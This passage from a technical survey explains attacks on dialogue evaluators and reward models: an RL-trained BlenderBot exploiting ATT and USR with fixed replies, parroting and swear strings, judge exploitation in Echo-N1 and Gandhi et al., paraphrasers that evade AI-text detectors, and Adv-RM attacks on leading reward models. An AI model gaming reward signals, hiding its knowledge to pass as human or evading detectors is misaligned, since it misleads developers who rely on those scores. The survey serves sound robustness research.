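The attacker was also BlenderBot. It wrote a reply to each conversation, the evaluator scored the reply, and reinforcement learning adjusted BlenderBot to raise the score. A second network learned to predict the score, and BlenderBot learned from the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Subtracting the prediction serves the same purpose as subtracting the average in ATT.

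The Zurich team ran the attack on three datasets: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues (in which someone describes an emotional experience) and PersonaChat (in which two people with assigned profiles get to know each other). They did ten runs for each of six evaluators on each dataset, 180 in total, and kept the highest-scoring run from each set of ten. Each run had 15 epochs of 500 updates. The attackers trained on each dataset's validation conversations, and the reported scores come from its test conversations.

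BlenderBot nearly always ended up using one of three degenerate strategies. In 13 of the 18 combinations of evaluator and dataset, it gave the same reply to every conversation. In three, it repeated the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I" or adding a few words in front. In the other two, it filled a template with words from the conversation, as in "i'm not sure if i'd like to [words from the conversation]."

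To sort the runs without reading thousands of replies, the team measured how often the most common reply occurred, how varied the vocabulary was, and how much the replies overlapped with the conversation. For example, if one reply made up more than 70% of a run's output, they classified the run as using a fixed reply. These rules classified 72% of cases, and the team sorted the rest by hand. The same measures are useful during training. In one run, the share of identical replies rose from 0 to 0.94 as the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Partway through, the attacker briefly became less repetitive, apparently while it was switching to a better fixed reply.

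#### What the attackers found

The strategies scored higher on average than human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. These are the average scores on PersonaChat:

| Evaluator | Human replies | BlenderBot before the attack | Copied context | Attacker's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.925 | 0.977 (fixed reply) |
| USR masked-word | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.794 | 0.852 (fixed reply) |
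| USR combined | 7.512 | 6.797 | 8.933 | 7.542 (parroting) |
| MAUDE | 0.951 | 0.844 | 0.898 | 0.933 (fixed reply) |
| Blender score | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.223 | 0.250 (fixed reply) |
| ATT | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.813 (fixed reply) |

For the evaluators other than ATT, the fixed replies were ordinary sentences. MAUDE's fixed reply on PersonaChat was "What kind of work do you have?" followed by a question about hobbies, which would be acceptable in many first conversations. The reply that ATT scored at 0.813 began "yea!!! 1!! 2!! 3!!" and continued with asterisks, brackets and one swear word over and over. On average, ATT scored it more than 300 times as high as the human-written replies.

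The attacker varied this string. Its most common reply made up only 14% of its output on PersonaChat, and the rest used the same tokens in other orders and amounts. But the team got the 0.813 by scoring this one string as the answer to every test conversation, so it is a universal response.

ATT's fixed reply on DailyDialog was a similar jumble and scored 0.435 on average, compared with 0.0006 for human replies. Its fixed reply on Empathetic Dialogues was closer to English and included "I felt SO SO ASHAmed of myself. I felt so embar assed." That reply averaged 0.731, compared with 0.120 for human replies, though embarrassment does suit some of the conversations in that dataset.

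If the released evaluator combined ATT's two classifiers as the paper describes, a score of 0.813 also implies that both failed. The combined score is the geometric mean of two numbers that can't exceed 1, so neither can be below 0.813², or about 0.66. The same limit holds for averages over many conversations. The human-vs-random classifier would therefore have given the swearing an average of at least 0.66, although Gao and colleagues had added it to stop universal responses. It had apparently been trained only on text written by people, so its training had not taught it to reject such strings.

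The USR retrieval score failed in a similar way. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected bland replies to score about 0.5 on it, because such replies appear in the training data both as true replies and as random ones. That reasoning applies only to replies common in the data. The attacker found an uncommon reply, a few sentences about loving music, that scored 0.977 on average.

#### Copied context

A separate test, which needed no training, copied the conversation back as the reply. The Zurich team concluded that only ATT was immune to this. ATT scored the copies below human replies on all three datasets, which is consistent with its 0.967 on the parrot test. The other evaluators usually gave the copies high scores, often higher than they gave human replies.

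On Empathetic Dialogues, however, ATT scored the copies higher than BlenderBot's normal replies. The copies averaged 0.054 and the normal replies 0.001, even though people had rated the normal replies 1.64 out of 2. On this dataset, a developer using ATT to choose between chatbots would have preferred one that only copies to a good one.

The copying results also show that reinforcement learning didn't find the worst flaws. On DailyDialog, the attacker raised the USR masked-word score to 0.505, while copying scored 0.811. On the combined score, copying beat the attacker's strategy on every dataset. An evaluator that resists a reinforcement learning attack may therefore still fail against a simpler one, so it is best to test against both.

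Evaluators in other fields have since had the same problem. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes systems built to exploit four evaluators of corrected grammar. These systems outscored some of the best real correction systems. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that various flaws in MetricX, a current translation evaluator, lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

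### Agreement with human ratings

An evaluator can resist attacks and still be useless, for instance by giving every reply the same low score. Human ratings are needed to rule this out, and the Zurich team collected them too. They took 100 conversations from each dataset, gathered replies from several chatbots and one person, and had three crowdworkers rate each reply from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). These are the rank correlations between the evaluators' scores and the average ratings:

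| Evaluator | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.561 | 0.524 | 0.605 |
| USR masked-word | 0.138 | 0.452 | 0.303 |
| USR combined | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| MAUDE | 0.211 | 0.086 | 0.357 |
| Blender score | 0.201 | 0.287 | 0.266 |
| ATT | 0.154 | 0.385 | −0.099 |

The USR retrieval score had the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human ratings on every dataset, yet it gave replies copied from the context 0.998 on DailyDialog and 0.996 on Empathetic Dialogues. The rated replies included no attacker's output, so these correlations couldn't have revealed the flaw. A developer has to measure resistance to attack separately from agreement with people on ordinary replies.

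The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATT because the team trained the USR models on each dataset but used ATT as released, after training on Reddit alone. Still, a correlation of −0.099 means that on PersonaChat, ATT tended to give slightly lower scores to the responses people liked more.

#### Ratings measure something ATT was not trained on

ATT learned to recognise human replies rather than good ones. Seven of the eight replies to each PersonaChat conversation came from chatbots, so the correlation mostly depends on how ATT ranks chatbot replies. BlenderBot's replies there had an average rating of 1.51 and an average ATT score of 0.0006, while the lowest-rated chatbot had a rating of 0.68 and a higher ATT score of 0.0013. BlenderBot's replies may have been easier to identify as machine-written. If so, ATT did what it was trained to do, but that task was the wrong one for predicting human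 ratings.

Mehri and Eskenazi objected to discriminators because training one means treating every human reply as perfect and every machine reply as bad. In the ratings they collected, human replies varied in quality. On Topical-Chat, the original human replies averaged 4.25 out of 5, and new ones written for the study averaged 4.80.

Li and colleagues do provide some evidence in favour of discriminators. Their judges preferred an adversarially trained generator's replies 62% of the time and an older system's 18% of the time, with ties in the rest. But the two kinds of system differed by at most 0.025 in adversarial success, a very small difference given the judges' clear preference.

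#### Comparing replies across conversations

The team computed each correlation across all the replies in a dataset, which compares replies from different conversations. ATT's pairwise loss lets the level of the scores differ between conversations, so the correlation could be poor even if ATT ranked the replies within each conversation perfectly.

This might account for part of ATT's result, and it is easy to check by computing the correlation within each conversation and averaging across conversations. If ATT did much better that way, it could still be used to choose among replies to the same message.

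#### Two nearly identical rows

On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the human replies oddly have almost the same results as those of a chatbot called the BERT ranker, which affects the comparison with people. Five of the six average scores, including ATT's, are identical to the last printed digit. The Blender scores and human ratings differ slightly. The paper doesn't explain the similarity.

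A ranker picks existing replies instead of writing new ones, so it may usually have picked the true human reply. An evaluator would give identical texts identical scores, while crowdworkers could rate them differently. But then the Blender scores should be identical too, and they aren't. Copying part of one row into the other by mistake would also produce this pattern.

The human averages of 0.0006 and 0.120 are less certain than they look until someone explains this problem. The PersonaChat results, where ATT did worst, don't have it.

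#### How much agreement to expect

Human raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any evaluator can do. In Mehri and Eskenazi's study, pairs of raters had an average rank correlation of 0.72 on Topical-Chat and 0.66 on PersonaChat. The raters were dialogue researchers who had done a trial round, discussed it and revised the instructions. Crowdworkers without this preparation may well agree less.

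Correlations also depend on whether they are calculated over single replies or whole systems. USR's combined score had correlations of 0.42 and 0.47 with ratings of single replies on these two datasets, but 1.0 on both when Mehri and Eskenazi averaged the scores for each source of replies and compared the averages. There were only five sources on one dataset and four on the other, and a random ordering of four sources has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Mehri and Eskenazi advised using USR to tune a chatbot during development, not to claim that one system is better than another.

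### Why ATT failed against the new attacker

Gao and colleagues had argued that an ideal discriminator would fail only on replies very similar to human ones. The released ATT evaluator does not meet this standard, since in the fresh attack it gave its highest scores to strings that no one would mistake for conversation. The attack also shows that 30 or 40 successful rounds against one family of attackers are not enough to make an evaluator safe to optimise against.

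The gains on Reddit, including those against GPT-3, remain valid. The attack also doesn't show that the training rounds were useless, because the Zurich team did not attack the supervised classifier that ATT started from. That classifier might have failed faster or accepted even worse replies.

The team did not investigate why ATT failed. Several explanations are possible, but they are inferences from the two papers and from work on DialogRPT.

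**The conversations were not from Reddit.** ATT gave human replies on PersonaChat an average of 0.0024, so they clearly differed in some way from its training data. The formatting alone might explain the low scores. The examples printed in the paper have spaces before punctuation marks, and those from PersonaChat are all in lower case, which is unusual on Reddit. The asterisks and swearing in the winning string are less unusual there. Restoring normal formatting and scoring the replies again would quickly test this explanation.

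The original classifiers also performed poorly outside Reddit, even without an attack. Vasselli and colleagues measured a rank correlation of only 0.016 between DialogRPT's overall score and human ratings on DailyDialog. The human-vs-machine classifier alone had a correlation of −0.082 with ratings of naturalness.

The change of domain probably made ATT easier to break, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The human-vs-random classifier did fairly well on unfamiliar data when it only had to rank ordinary replies. When Gao and colleagues had it find the true reply among 19 random ones, it succeeded 62% of the time on DailyDialog and 48% on PersonaChat, compared with 5% for guessing. The attack also broke the USR models, even though they had trained on the datasets it used.

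**The attacker was new.** ATT's own attackers always started from DialoGPT and probably had much less training. BlenderBot writes differently, so it tries different replies, and the team kept the best of ten runs. Different attackers can find different flaws, which would explain why BlenderBot found one that the others had missed. If so, BlenderBot should also be able to break ATT on Reddit conversations, since this explanation doesn't depend on the domain.

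**The score had no fixed level.** This explains human scores as low as 0.0024, which would be harmless if everything else scored even lower. It can't explain why the swearing scored higher than the human replies, because adding the same amount to every raw score never changes their order. Suppose a single classifier gave a typical human reply the average score of 0.0024 and a typical swearing reply the average of 0.813. Their raw scores would be about −6.0 and 1.5. Adding 6 to both raises the human reply to 0.49, but it also raises the swearing to 0.999. Calibration would make the scores easier to read but wouldn't fix the failure.

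The Zurich team attacked a finished evaluator that was not retrained afterwards, whereas ATT's procedure would have added the new strings to the training data and continued training. The human-vs-machine classifier would almost certainly have learned to reject strings of asterisks and swear words. The paper has no data on the more important question of how long the next attacker would have needed to find something else that worked.

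The first two explanations fit the evidence best, and a fairly small experiment could separate them. A developer could run both DialoGPT and BlenderBot as attackers, with the same number of updates, on Reddit and on PersonaChat. If BlenderBot fails on Reddit and both attackers succeed on PersonaChat, the domain is the cause, and retraining on PersonaChat conversations should help. If BlenderBot succeeds on both, the evaluator needs a wider range of attackers. Attacking the supervised classifier in the same four settings would show how much protection the rounds had provided. The developer could then resume the defence with the new strings and attack the result with a third chatbot not used in training.

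## Telling human from machine when the generator is a current language model

ATT's accuracy was only 0.626 on sampled replies from GPT-3, the strongest generator in its tests. Newer language models write far more like people. A discriminator can only learn from differences between human and machine replies, so even the best possible discriminator becomes less accurate as those differences shrink.

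### The best possible accuracy

Suppose someone asks "Are you coming to the party on Saturday?" To keep the arithmetic short, assume that people and the machine choose from the same four replies.

| Reply | Probability for people | Probability for the machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, what time does it start?" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Can't, I'm working" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "I'd love to come!" | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
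| "Who else is going?" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A discriminator sees one reply at a time, and half of the replies come from each source. The best it can do is to name whichever source gives that reply more often. It is then right with probability

½ (0.50 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.625

In general, the best possible accuracy is half the sum of the larger probability for each reply y:

best accuracy = ½ Σ_y max[p_human(y), p_machine(y)]

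The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the formula becomes

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ_y |p_human(y) − p_machine(y)|

TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no replies in common. The differences in the table add up to 0.50, so TV is 0.25 and the limit is 0.625. A larger network or more training data can't raise this limit. Over many conversations, TV is the average of the distances for the individual contexts.

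The limit is somewhat higher for pairwise accuracy, because the discriminator can compare a human reply with a machine reply to the same message. In the party example, the best pairwise accuracy is about 0.65. For any two distributions, it can't exceed

½ + TV − ½ TV²

which is 0.72 for a distance of 0.25. If ATT's 0.626 is a pairwise accuracy, the distance between GPT-3's sampled replies and the human ones was at least 0.14. It could be much larger, since ATT may have missed many of the differences.

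Seeing more text from the same source also helps. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) summarises a dispute between two studies. One used the total variation distance to argue that machine text is hard to detect, while the other proved that reliable detection is possible unless human and machine text have exactly the same distribution. Both can be right, because small differences add up over many samples. Given 50 independent replies to the party question, all from one source, an ideal detector would name the source correctly at least 93% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether an account is a bot, but not for an evaluator that has to score a single reply.

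### What happens to training near the limit

When a discriminator classifies only 52% of single replies correctly, a developer can train a better one to check whether the generator's replies are really that hard to tell from human ones. An accuracy of 70% on new data would show that the distance between the distributions of human and machine replies is at least 0.4. If every discriminator tried so far fails, the distance may still be large, because a better one might succeed.

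ATT's stopping rule also depends on the distance. With the accuracy threshold c_hi at 0.75, the pairwise formula requires a distance of at least 0.29 for every stored dataset, including the generator's ordinary replies. If those replies are closer than that to human replies, the evaluator can't reach the threshold by learning general differences between the two. It will use up its training steps in every round and may start memorising individual training pairs.

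The discriminator also gives low scores to some good machine replies. The ideal score from the GAN proof is p_human / (p_human + p_machine), which gives "I'd love to come!" 0.33 and "Who else is going?" 0.67. Both are good answers, but the first scores lower because the machine gives it twice as often as people do. A generator rewarded for this score learns to be less enthusiastic, which makes it more humanlike but not necessarily a better chatbot.

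Some of the remaining differences favour the machine. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test were especially accurate when they based their verdict on a speaker's lack of knowledge, such as not knowing something that any AI should know. Rewarding a chatbot for passing as human would therefore teach it to hide what it knows.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

Human judges provide another estimate of how close current models are to people. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, but only 36% of the time without this persona. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 56% with the persona and 38% without it. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

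A model that interrogators judge to be the human 73% of the time passes Turing's test, but this rate also shows that they could tell the two apart. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations contained a fairly reliable difference, but the interrogators misinterpreted it. A classifier trained on labelled examples would learn to interpret it correctly.

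The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* suggests how people fail to tell a human from a language model. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. The judges' most common criterion was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a person. They did better when they relied on known limitations of language models. With so few judges, the results are compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 68%.

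People did much better in some other tests. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit, and only one participant misidentified the language model. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people took part in group chats and told humans from AI agents with 72.1% accuracy. The agents wrote much longer messages on average, though their short ones often resembled human messages. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, no system passed. Participants with the most AI experience were right 78.8% of the time, and those with the least 64.2%.

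These tests used different models, prompts and conversation lengths, so they don't give a single answer to how human current models sound. They also can't separate good imitation from poor judging.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) made that separation possible by giving the same conversations to automated judges. It used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment, and the judges had to identify which speaker in each pair was human and which was AI. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge got right.

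| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 54.6 | 68.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9 | 95.8 | 59.0 |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4 | about the same | about the same |

Human judges were close to chance overall, but the transcripts evidently contained much more evidence than the judges used. GPTZero classified single dialogues with 77.4% accuracy. By the formula for single samples, the distance between the human and AI dialogues was therefore at least about 0.55. The distance for a single reply would be smaller, because these were whole dialogues.

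The results depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored below 50%. A classifier trained on word frequencies in these transcripts scored 47.0%, while a small neural language model trained on the same data scored 78.5%. A developer who tried only the weak judges would have wrongly concluded that the AI speakers were indistinguishable from people.

GPTZero got only 59% of the ELIZA pairs right, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 got them all right. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects text from language models rather than from machines in general. They also caution that the best judges are newer than the AI speakers and may have seen those models' output in training, so these judges may do worse on speakers of their own generation.

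### Echo-N1's human-likeness reward

Some chatbots are trained partly to sound human. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot using reinforcement learning, with one reward for empathy and another for human-likeness. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

"Adversarial Turing Tests" first used existing language models to judge whether each reply came from a person. The chatbot's reward kept rising, but its replies became strange. The paper kept these replies as a test set of hard negatives and trained its own judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering "human" or "machine". The chatbot gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds "human" more likely and 0 otherwise.

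The judge's training data came in three forms:

- **Single utterances.** Annotators or language models wrote these, and the judge sees them without any conversation.
- **Replies in context.** The researchers took conversations between people and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a language model.
- **Shuffled contexts.** They swapped the last user messages of two conversations but left the replies in place, so that each reply now answers the wrong message.

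Training a judge without context led to severe reward hacking. The chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't make sense in the conversation. The judge can't detect this because its input doesn't include what the chatbot is replying to.

The shuffled conversations were meant to fix the problem by making the judge check whether the reply follows from the previous message. ATT's human-vs-random classifier serves the same purpose. The paper doesn't give the label for shuffled examples, but it was presumably "machine", since labelling them "human" would teach the judge to ignore the context. If so, the judge's score mixes human origin with relevance, and a low score could mean either that a machine wrote the reply or that the reply was irrelevant.

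The judges' accuracy on the two test sets was a poor guide to which one would work in training:

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge without context did better on both sets, and much better on the hard negatives, yet it was the one the chatbot exploited. The judge with context accepted more than two-thirds of the hard negatives, but Zhang and colleagues found it the only usable option for training. This is probably because the hard negatives came from attacks on other judges. They contained odd wording that the judge without context was good at spotting, but a chatbot trained against that judge found a different flaw. The judge with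 context accepted so many strange replies that it is unclear whether it would withstand a longer attack.

Echo-N1, the finished chatbot, scored 3.12 on the human-likeness part of a public role-play benchmark, up from 2.85 for the base model. Training on example conversations had already raised the score to 3.08, so most of the gain came before the reward was used in reinforcement learning. In comparisons of empathetic replies, a prompted model rated Echo-N1 above the base model 79.9% of the time. Echo-N1 also succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated support conversations, while the base model succeeded in none.

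Most of these tests measured empathy, and the researchers added the two rewards together, so it is unclear how much human-likeness contributed. The training also lowered the score on a private test of skills such as remembering the conversation and staying in character, from 45.5 to 34.6.

### Learning from human replies without a judge

A model can also learn to sound human without a discriminator. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict the next line of conversations from DailyDialog. It compared two training signals, each with and without letting the model write out its reasoning first.

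One signal came from a language-model judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B. It compared the model's reply with the human reply in the dataset and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including the same information. The other signal was the log-probability the model assigned to the human reply. Without reasoning, training on this second signal is ordinary training on example conversations.

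With reasoning, the probability of a reply y to a conversation x depends on the reasoning z, which varies from one attempt to the next. Computing the total over all possible reasoning is impractical, so the researchers maximised a lower bound:

log p(y | x) = log E_z[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

E_z is the average over the reasoning that the model might write. Suppose the model writes each of two thoughts half the time, and the human reply has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.05 after the other. The average probability is 0.125, whose logarithm is −2.08, while the average of the two logarithms is lower, at −2.30. Raising the average of the logarithms makes the human reply more probable after each thought, and a policy gradient makes the more helpful thought more common.

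Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the more appropriate reply.

| Training | Mean log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Human replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
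| Human replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the replies became much less human. Reasoning helped the model exploit the judge. It also improved the log-probability when the model learned from human replies, though the difference in win rates between the last two rows is too small to mean much with 100 replies.

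The models trained with the judge wrote very long replies, repeated details or whole lines from the conversation, asked pointless questions, and offered several alternative replies in parentheses. Better filtering and a reward based on length stopped some of these problems, but others replaced them. The judge had looked reasonable beforehand, after the researchers dropped two criteria on which even Claude Opus 4.5 agreed poorly with people. On the two they kept, the small judge's scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Opus 4.5.

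All the tricks were less effective against Opus 4.5 itself, though Gandhi and colleagues give no figures. A stronger judge therefore seems to resist tricks developed against a weaker one. They didn't train against Opus 4.5 because of the cost, so it might still have flaws that a model trained on its scores would find.

Training a chatbot on human replies gives it no chance to earn rewards for strange replies, because its own replies are never scored. It also directly reduces the difference between the model's distribution of replies and the human one. But this method doesn't provide a way to evaluate chatbots. When a language model's probabilities are used to score another chatbot's replies, strange replies can again earn high scores, as the attack on the Blender score showed.

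### Detectors trained against a rewriter

Detectors of machine-written text are the closest current work to ATT. Schools and publishers want to know whether a person wrote a passage, so human origin is the right target for these detectors. Hu and colleagues trained their detector, RADAR, against a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites machine text to make the detector mistake it for human writing.

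Training begins with 160,000 human-written documents. A separate language model reads the opening of each document and writes a continuation, and these continuations are the machine text. In each round, the paraphraser rewrites some of this text, and its reward is the detector's estimate of how likely the result is to be human-written. The paraphraser learns by proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that limits how far the model can change in one step. The detector then trains on the human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases.

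Unlike ATT, RADAR keeps the paraphraser's weights from round to round and discards old paraphrases. An extra term in the paraphraser's loss encourages varied output, much as ATT's temperature changes do. RADAR's detector labels each text separately, which sets the absolute level of its scores, whereas ATT's compares pairs.

Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on text from eight language models. They first paraphrased the text with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they hadn't used in training. RADAR's AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random human text as more human than a random machine text, was 31.64% higher than the best existing detector's. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo had not learned from RADAR's scores, so this tested RADAR on an unseen generator, not against a fresh attack like the one that broke ATT.

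*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor called GREATER, which updates its attacker and detector in the same training step. The attacker changes individual words. Attacks on the detector succeeded 5.53% of the time on average.

Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, designed a detector called REACT for cases with little training data. A language model rewrites each training text to sound more human, and the detector learns to label every rewrite as machine text, even if a person wrote the original. A second loss pulls the detector's internal representations of a text and its rewrite together if the original was machine text, and pushes them apart if a person wrote it. The rewrites get a lower weight so that they don't dominate training.

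With a few dozen to a few hundred training examples, REACT averaged 93.6% accuracy on four datasets of unaltered text. An ordinary classifier built on the same language model averaged 88.4%, ahead of GREATER (87.2%) and RADAR (85.4%). Adversarial training with little data can evidently make a detector less accurate on unaltered text. Four kinds of attack succeeded against REACT 10% of the time on average.

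*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that a detector trained on ordinary GPT-4o text was right 98.1% of the time on similar text but only 77.0% on adversarial rewrites. Training on such rewrites raised accuracy on them to 94.8% without lowering it on ordinary text. Performance fell when the adversarial text came from GPT-5.1, which had not supplied the training data, but the AUROC stayed above 0.94.

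A high AUROC doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The detector that got only 77.0% of the rewrites right had an AUROC of 0.939 on them. It ranked the texts well, but its cut-off between human and machine was in the wrong place for this kind of text. A developer who applies a detector to a new generator may need to set the cut-off again using labelled text from that generator.

These detectors mostly recognise wording. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a proposed defence that paraphrases a document five times and scores the paraphrases instead of the original. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases took on the style of the model that wrote them. A passage can therefore keep its meaning but get a very different score, so these scores are unsuitable for judging whether a reply is helpful or correct.

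Dialogue also gives a detector less text to judge. RADAR was trained on machine-written passages of up to 200 tokens, while a reply may be only two words long. When people and language models are equally likely to reply "Me too!" in a given conversation, even an ideal discriminator has to score that reply 0.5.

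## Hardening an evaluator that scores quality

Every reply from ATT's attacker is a correct negative example because a machine wrote it. This doesn't hold if the evaluator is supposed to score quality. An attacker rewarded for high scores may find nonsense that the evaluator overrates, but it may also learn to write good replies. Labelling all its output as bad would then teach the evaluator to reject good replies.

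Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mislabelling harms a detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a detector to recognise replies that exploit a reward model, using an attacker's replies as the bad examples. The detector's average AUROC was 0.74 when they used all of these replies and 0.82 when they first removed the ones that might be good.

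*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model instead of having people check every reply, which is slow and expensive when an attacker writes thousands of them. Its method, Adv-RM, looks for replies that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, and treats the low score as evidence that the reply is bad.

### How Adv-RM selects bad replies

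Let R₁ be the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and R₂ the score from the second model. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. For a prompt x and a reply y, the attacker's reward is

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary replies to x, which come from the language model before any attack training. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12. C is a penalty large enough that a reply below the threshold nearly always earns less than one above it. (The paper lists C as −25, but subtracting a negative number would reward replies for missing the threshold, so the intended value is presumably 25.)

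The large λ matters because two reward models can give a good reply different scores. If they score one reply at 4 and 2 and another at 1 and −1, the gap is 2 in both cases. With λ at 10, the first reply gets 4 − 20 = −16 and the second gets 1 + 10 = 11, so the attacker learns to write replies that the second model scores low.

Here is an example with invented scores. The prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?", T(x) is 0.2, λ is 10 and C is 25.

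| Reply | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct instructions | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 − 14 = −12.5 |
| The question repeated five times | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.9 + 20 = 20.9 |
| A vague but passable answer | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 |
| Random letters | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 − 25 = −27.5 |

The attacker learns by a policy gradient that compares each of four replies with the average of the other three, which is ATT's rule up to a constant factor. The target scores the clear instructions highest, but training makes them less probable and increases the probability of the repeated question the most.

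After the attack, a filter selects which replies become training data. A reply must score above T(x), and its value of R₁ − λR₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies. If that average is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the repeated question passes at 2.3 standard deviations above average, while the vague answer fails at 0.5. With λ this large, the result depends almost entirely on the second model's score. A reply that the target scores at 1 passes only if the second model scores it below about −1.7.

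Each reply that passes becomes the rejected half of a training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary reply, to the same prompt, that the target scores above T(x). If the target gives the preferred reply 0.6 and the rejected one 0.9, it ranks them in the wrong order, and training on the pairwise loss corrects this. Bukharin and colleagues write that the rejected reply always has the higher score, but the rules they describe only require both replies to score above average, so some pairs may already be in the right order.

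### Disagreement as a sign of low quality

Adv-RM depends on the assumption that a reply is probably bad if the two models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. They used it to relabel a preference dataset, then trained two smaller reward models on the new labels, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data.

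The correlation between the models' disagreement and the large model's score was −0.05 on ordinary replies, so disagreement did not predict quality there. It was −0.70 on the attacker's replies, where the models disagreed much more. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements are useful for finding bad replies, but that penalising every small disagreement while training a chatbot may just add noise.

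The paper uses one symbol for both plain disagreement and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂, so it is unclear which one these correlations refer to. The −0.05 probably refers to plain disagreement. With λ around 10, the weighted difference is almost the second model's score with the sign reversed, so a correlation near zero would mean that the second model could hardly judge ordinary replies.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

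An attack succeeds if it produces two replies that the target and a more trustworthy judge rank in opposite orders. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models near the top of RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models prefer the better of two replies. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged the attacks separately.

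| Target | Synonym swaps, human judges | Over-long training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

("Over-long training" means optimising a chatbot on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results.)

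With 50 pairs, the human figures of 83% and 79% have a margin of error of 10 points or slightly more. The choice of judge changes the result by much more than that. Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful, perhaps because the same replies fooled it too. A developer who relied on that judge alone would have thought the 70B model fairly robust.

The attacker found a different flaw in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model overrated replies without punctuation. Sai and colleagues had found two of these flaws in ADEM, an evaluator thousands of times smaller than these reward models. ADEM scored repeated contexts and unpunctuated replies above the originals.

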